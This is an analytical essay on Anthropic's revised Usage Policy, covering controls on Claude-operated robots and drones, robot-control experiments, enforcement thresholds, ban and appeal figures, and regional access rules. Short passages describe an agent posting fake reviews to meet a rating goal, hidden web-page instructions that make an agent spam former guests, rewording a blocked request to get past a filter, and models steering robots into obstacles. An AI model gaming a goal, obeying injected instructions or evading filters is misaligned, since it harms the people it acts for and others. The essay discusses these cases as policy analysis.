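Anthropic excludes consumer and household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits, if "the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience". This probably means the worst outcome that a sensible person would plan for. A strict reading would exclude almost nothing that moves, since someone could trip over even a robot vacuum cleaner and break a hip. On the looser reading, the vacuum cleaner is excluded, but an oven that Claude can switch on isn't, and neither is a robot lawnmower with exposed blades.

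The controls also don't apply to plans, code or commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. For example, Claude can write a program for a milling machine if a machinist checks the cutting depth and clamp positions before running it. The exclusion no longer applies if the machinist stops reading the programs after the first 50, or if Claude adjusts the cutting speed while the machine is running, because nobody reviews those instructions first.

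The rule also doesn't cover uses that only monitor equipment, or laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments. An open robot arm that carries samples between instruments is not enclosed, so it may need the controls even if the samples are only salt water.

### How well models control robots

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has published most of the relevant experiments. Berman and colleagues tested models from several companies on simulated and real robots. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog in *Project Fetch*, the second phase of an earlier experiment. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the research company Andon Labs tested how well 15 models could use a small indoor drone to find and follow a person.

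| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moving kitchen objects by directly controlling a simulated arm | Models succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts | Berman and colleagues |
| Getting a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor | No model succeeded | Berman and colleagues |
| Walking a real robot dog around an office corridor | No model succeeded | Berman and colleagues |
| Four programming tasks with a robot dog | Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes; a human team took 181 with Claude's help and another took 361 without | Ilie and colleagues |
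| Getting the robot dog to fetch a ball on its own | Opus 4.7 failed | Ilie and colleagues |
| Five parts of the drone task, in simulation | Fable 5 matched a team of people and AI on three on average, and on four in its best runs | Anthropic |

The models were much better at writing software for a robot, or at directing an existing controller, than at controlling its joints directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands per second, at least 200 times as many as a model can send. They paused the simulation while each model prepared its next command, so the results for legged robots show what a model could do if it were fast enough.

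Mythos Preview's success rate with the arm rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks when it had a small aid, a marker it could move across the camera image to check what was under it and how far away it was. A safety test of Claude without such tools could therefore seriously underestimate what it can do in a factory.

Putting a language model in charge of a good controller can also make it perform worse. Berman and colleagues paired models with MolmoAct, a network trained to move robot arms, and let them accept or change its commands. On familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode its commands too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do, the strongest models helped.

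Several of the failures were physical:

- Opus 4.6 noticed a bin in front of a real robot dog, wrongly concluded that it was out of the way, and walked the dog into it. The dog caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it.
- Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sent the dog charging at a glass door because it had seen the target's reflection there. Someone stopped the dog before it hit the door.
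- Fable 5 flew the real drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a person caused the most alarming incident. A team using Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The event's organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off. A limit on the dog's operating area would have helped, whereas a speed limit would have made little difference because the dog was only walking.

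These incidents support both the human stop and the independent limits. But they are only anecdotes, and nobody compared robots with and without the controls, so it is unknown how many accidents the controls would prevent. Outside evidence is more limited. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but had trouble following the required protocol and ending the task. Trouble ending the task matters for safety because a drone still has to stop after it reaches its target.

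The results are also improving quickly. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 couldn't do the robot dog tasks by itself. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team on the tasks people had completed. The quantum computing company QuEra reports that a controller developed by an AI agent did well on a narrow task, restoring a laser's exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. That success rate is excellent for a laser, but an industrial press that failed to stop seven times in a thousand would be far too dangerous.

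### One person and many machines

Anthropic doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. If someone watches 20 warehouse robots on 20 screens and looks at each for three seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can travel more than 80 metres between looks. The supervisor can technically stop it, but is unlikely to see a collision coming.

The independent limits therefore have to provide most of the protection for fast machines. A supervisor is more useful for slow or unusual problems, such as robots that keep stacking crates in front of an emergency exit. Some of these problems take expertise to recognise. When protein samples foamed in a test of the hardware standard, researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to Claude that the errors were physical and not software bugs. A person watching 20 laboratories might also have missed the foam.

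The hardware standard will make this problem more common, because Anthropic promotes it for running several instruments at once and around the clock. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) raised concerns about permissions and monitoring. The words "at any time" seem to require a supervisor on the night shift too, unless the work falls under an exclusion. A technician who is asleep at home and relies on a phone alarm can't observe anything until the alarm goes off.

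In its drone study, Anthropic warns that once models become reliable, people will feel pressure to treat human oversight as a cost. The present wording does little to counter that pressure. A company could give one person so many machines to watch on screen that the supervision was worthless, and still argue that it complied. A better rule would require that the supervisor can realistically notice a problem and stop the machine before it hurts someone.

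### Machinery, vehicle and medical-device law

Anthropic's controls apply in addition to the law and don't replace any certification. A self-driving lorry that meets all three controls still needs whatever approval the law requires. A machine that a regulator has approved to run unattended would still break Anthropic's rule if Claude controlled it and nobody was able to watch.

A new Machinery Regulation will apply in Europe from 20 January 2027, ten weeks after the revised policy took effect. According to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the regulation covers AI-based safety functions for the first time, and for high-risk categories the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough. TNW suggests that a file that limits a robot arm's speed under Anthropic's hardware standard could count as a regulated safety component. Keeping Claude out of the safety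 function, as Anthropic's policy requires, may make approval easier, because an ordinary speed limiter involves no AI.

The rule is harder to apply to medical devices. An insulin pump works while its wearer is asleep, so it is unclear who can observe and stop it at any time. A trained patient might count as the qualified individual during the day, but at night the pump would need a carer or a remote monitoring service.

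### Clarification or change?

The controls are new, judging by the earlier wording. Before the revision, Anthropic's terms already made users responsible for "all Actions", so a robot builder could tell who would be blamed for an accident. But even a careful customer could not have worked out from this that the robot needed an independent speed limit. Anthropic describes the change as adding controls, and Cornelißen also labels the rule as new.

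The enforcement test weakly supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's threat intelligence report includes no case about an unsafe civilian machine, but it covers deliberate misuse, so such a case probably wouldn't have appeared anyway.

The permissions test gives the clearest result. From 12 November, a warehouse could no longer run Claude-controlled robots overnight with no supervisor and a speed limit that existed only in Claude's instructions, even if the robots had never hurt anyone.

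Devices that treat patients may be an exception, because the revision could relax the rules for them. The old policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, required professional review, which for a pump would have meant that a professional approved every change of dose. The new policy provides for some pumps to adjust doses without approval if they have the three controls, but it still lists adjusting a dose among the medical recommendations that need review. If both rules applied, no pump could act by itself and the category for such devices would have little purpose, so Anthropic probably means the machine rule to take priority.

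## How the rules are enforced and who is shut out

Anthropic enforces the Usage Policy mostly by monitoring what people send to Claude and restricting accounts it considers suspicious. It can't check in person whether, for example, someone is watching the robots in a warehouse. Its leads come from its own detection systems and from user reports, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers some features of Claude.ai. The revision changes how sure the company has to be before it acts.

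### From "learn" to "suspect"

The September 2025 version let Anthropic slow down, suspend or terminate access "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. Rijo points out that the new text applies "if we suspect that you may have violated" it and adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access.

The difference matters most when Anthropic suspends someone by mistake. The old sentence gave no clear basis for such a suspension, because Anthropic can't learn of a violation that never happened. The new one does, provided that Anthropic really suspected a violation. The policy doesn't specify how strong the suspicion must be, or even require it to be reasonable. By the wording test, this change is an expansion, but of Anthropic's powers rather than of what customers are forbidden to do.

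In practice the company was probably acting on suspicion already. In the first half of 2026 it banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day, too many for its staff to have established the facts of each case. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), an article from the independent Russian news site Meduza, quotes a letter that a banned user in Georgia published in October. In it, Anthropic's security team wrote that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" linked to the account, and that staff had then confirmed the findings. Nobody has independently verified the letter.

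Warnings aren't new either. Anthropic (2025) listed them among its sanctions in February 2025 on its Transparency Hub, where it publishes enforcement figures. When Anthropic (2026) updated the hub in July, it still said it acted when it learned of a violation. The company evidently thought the old wording allowed millions of bans in six months.

The case for a lower threshold is that Anthropic can see little of what some users are doing, such as when weapons developers split their work between sessions, and may act too late. If it waits for certainty, a rocket may already have been launched. Banks likewise freeze a card when the spending looks odd, before they know whether it was stolen, and most customers are glad they do.

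A mistaken suspension can do more harm than a frozen bank card, which is easy to unfreeze and whose owner usually has another. A company whose 40 programmers work in Claude Code could lose days of work. The new threshold also applies to every rule and every sanction, so the text allows Anthropic to terminate an account because it suspects a little spam. A fairer policy would let Anthropic warn, slow down or temporarily suspend a customer on suspicion, but require better evidence before it closes an account permanently.

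Business customers' access also depends on how their own users behave. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both the customer and its users to comply with the Usage Policy. If a patient gets a clinic's appointment chatbot to write phishing emails, Anthropic sees requests from the account of the firm that built the chatbot. The milder sanctions are an improvement for such firms because a warning gives them a chance to block the patient before every clinic using the chatbot loses its booking system.

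Banned users can still log in to send an appeal to the Safeguards team, according to *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации* (roughly, "Claude has begun blocking Russians' accounts after verification"), an article by Balakirev (2026) for the Russian state news site Vesti. Balakirev also reports that users on the Free, Pro and Max plans can export their data, though how much they get may depend on the reason for the ban.

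The team that enforces the policy also hears the appeals. The letter from Georgia didn't name the rule that the user had broken, which makes it hard to write a convincing appeal. The policy includes no commitment to give reasons or meet a deadline.

### Blocked requests and verified users

The revision no longer implies that anyone whose outputs are blocked has done something wrong. The old policy said Anthropic might block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy".

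A blocked request can still count against a user, because Anthropic says only that a block doesn't indicate a violation "by itself". If a user rewords a blocked request 50 times in an hour to get it past the filter, Anthropic may reasonably suspect jailbreaking, and it can now suspend the user on that suspicion alone.

The Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program have "adjusted safeguards", which presumably let through some requests that the filters would block for other users. Anthropic does not list the eligibility criteria in the policy and says only that it "may offer" such programs, so nobody has a right to a place.

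Approval changes the filters but not the rules. A verified security tester still needs the owner's permission before breaking into a system, and a verified virologist still may not design a weapon.

Having to apply could put individuals at a disadvantage. The policy expressly allows work under bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Many of those outsiders are self-taught and work alone, and may find it harder than a large security firm to prove who they are and what they do.

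### Who answers for an agent

Anthropic makes users responsible for the agents they "build or deploy", so two firms can be responsible for the same agent. For example, a software company might build a marketing agent that a hotel deploys with the goal of raising its average rating to 4.5. If the agent starts posting fake guest reviews, both firms are responsible, even though nobody asked for the reviews and the hotel set the goal. The policy doesn't divide the responsibility between them, so they should do that in their contract.

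It also has no exception for users who took care or were victims of an attack. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page that make the hotel's agent send spam to 10,000 former guests, the hotel is a victim but is still responsible for the emails. This is harsh, though the hotel chose which tools to give the agent and could have made it ask a person before sending anything in bulk.

Anthropic doesn't require that step. It requires that someone be able to stop a robot arm controlled by Claude, but an agent that can delete a firm's whole customer database needs no supervisor unless its work includes a High-risk AI Recommendation. The risk of physical injury is a good reason to treat robots more strictly, but a weaker reason to have no controls at all for software agents, some of which can do more damage than a slow delivery robot.

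The rule mostly clarifies Anthropic's earlier terms and help article, which already held users responsible for their agents. For example, blaming its software would have excused a hotel no more in October 2026 than it does now.

### Bans, appeals and reports

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
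| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase on the hub or break the bans down by rule. The number of Claude users also grew, but probably not eightfold. A large share of the banned accounts may never have belonged to ordinary users, since the policy also bans automated sign-ups and one spammer can open thousands of accounts. The 11.4 million bans therefore don't mean that 11.4 million people misused Claude.

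Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but their success rate more than tripled. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or its reviewers became more lenient. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. This is roughly the minimum number of mistaken bans, because most banned users never appeal. If 1% of the accounts without an appeal belonged to people who had done nothing wrong, another 110,000 bans would have been mistakes. The published figures don't show the true share, which could be much lower or higher.

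All of these bans came before the new threshold, so they are not evidence of how it affects customers. The figures for the first half of 2027 will be the first to cover a full period under the new text.

The hub's figures on reports to outside bodies cover only child sexual abuse and exploitation. Anthropic sends these reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for them. Anthropic (2025) counted 613 reported pieces of content in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) counted 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026, the company lists 15,079 reports.

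Much of this growth probably comes from better detection. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic looked for known images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of uploads. It has since added a classifier that recognises new material. The classifier led to 2,018 of the latest reports, and fingerprints led to 12,614. Anthropic now counts reports instead of pieces of content, so the latest figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The company has also passed information about some weapons cases to public authorities, but the hub has no count of those cases.

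None of these numbers measures how many customers comply. A lender that hides its use of AI from applicants sends Claude the same bank statements as a lender that tells them, so Anthropic has little reason to ban either. A fall in bans could mean that people were behaving better or that detection systems were missing more violations. To measure compliance, Anthropic would need random samples of ordinary use, like the one it took before the midterms. It would also need to inspect some customers' offices to check duties such as human review.

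### The Supported Regions Policy

Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy lists the countries where it offers its products, so some people can't use Claude regardless of their conduct. Russia and China are not on the list. The Usage Policy treats violating this restriction, or helping someone else violate it, as abuse of the platform. The tests below follow the summaries in Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

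| Test | Whom it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Anyone in an unsupported region | A New Zealander on holiday in Moscow |
| Registration or headquarters | Organisations based there, and their employees abroad | A programmer in New Zealand who works for a Moscow bank |
| Majority ownership | Companies more than half owned from there, directly or indirectly | A Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner |
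| Control | Companies that people or organisations there control | A Cypriot firm whose Russian minority shareholder appoints the board |

Ownership can run through several companies. For example, a Russian company might own 60% of a holding company in Cyprus that owns 60% of a software firm in Berlin. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, so the Berlin firm could argue that it passes the ownership test. It would still fail the control test, because the Russian company controls the holding company, which controls the firm.

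Anthropic introduced the ownership rule in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* argued that companies under such control could use distillation to improve their own models and then compete with trusted American and allied firms. Anthropic also wanted advanced AI to serve "democratic interests". These reasons apply much more strongly to a Chinese AI laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore than to the Swedish carmaker, but Anthropic would find it hard to judge every foreign subsidiary separately.

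Access to Claude does not depend on citizenship. A Russian who lives in Berlin and works for a German company may use it, but a German there who works for a Moscow bank may not.

### Kommersant's report on Russian companies

On 11 November, the day before the revision took effect, Kommersant reported in a headline that Anthropic had tightened its rules for Russian companies. The article said the updated policy would block organisations registered in Russia or controlled by Russians, whatever their employees' citizenship or location. It said the block also covered access through cloud platforms and resellers, and called corporate control the key change.

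Kommersant correctly reported whom the policy excludes but was wrong about what was new. Meduza compared the May and November 2026 versions of the supported regions page and found no difference. The ownership rule was more than a year old by then. A Cypriot company with a Russian majority owner was shut out on both 11 and 12 November, so its permissions did not change. Kommersant itself noted that Anthropic's documents describe a clarification of earlier rules, which doesn't fit its headline.

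The article also said Anthropic was motivated by plans to sell shares to the public, which required it to eliminate revenue from customers who break the regional rules. This is a plausible reason for stricter enforcement, since investors dislike revenue that a company may have to give up. But Anthropic didn't give this reason for the ownership rule in 2025, and Kommersant didn't quote a statement to support it.

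Enforcement became visibly stricter that autumn. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) (roughly, "Claude users in Russia complain of blocked accounts") dates the first complaints to 1 October. One came from the head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, another from someone who had paid $200 a month for over a year. Such customers had apparently broken the existing rule for months without consequences, so its enforcement felt to them like a new ban.

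### Russian passports outside Russia

Users in supported countries have a stronger complaint about identity checks, which Anthropic began introducing in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Access from an unsupported region or the unauthorised resale of an account can trigger a check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users must show a physical identity document with a photo, and sometimes take a live selfie, through an outside company, Persona. Temporary paper documents don't qualify, which could exclude some refugees.

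In late October, Russian passport holders in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia reported losing their accounts after these checks. The user in New Zealand, a paying subscriber on a four-year visa, said on Reddit that the suspension came immediately after they uploaded their passport. Meduza also found a user whose appeal had failed.

It isn't clear that nationality caused these bans. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that it did. Some Chinese passport holders kept their accounts, while one passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. People who pass have little reason to post about it, so complaints on Reddit can't show how often a Russian or Chinese passport leads to a ban. And Anthropic may have checked these accounts because something else looked suspicious, such as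 an earlier connection from Russia.

Still, a suspension seconds after an upload suggests that the document influenced the decision. Anthropic may treat a Russian passport as a sign that its holder lives in Russia, unless other evidence outweighs it. That inference may be reasonable for someone who hides their location, but it is a poor one for someone with a valid New Zealand visa. It would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance that it uses the data only "to confirm who you are". Users told Meduza's reporters, or wrote online, that the bans also hit people abroad who had no residence permit. The company had not commented on the complaints by the end of October.

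Anthropic could fix much of this by accepting a visa, lease or local tax record as proof of residence, and telling banned users which test they failed. These changes wouldn't stop people from buying access through unauthorised resellers, which Anthropic's policy already forbids. OpenAI has given intermediaries more of the enforcement work. From 20 November, it requires a review of services that connect users directly to its models, and EconoTimes reports that those services must investigate suspected violations themselves.
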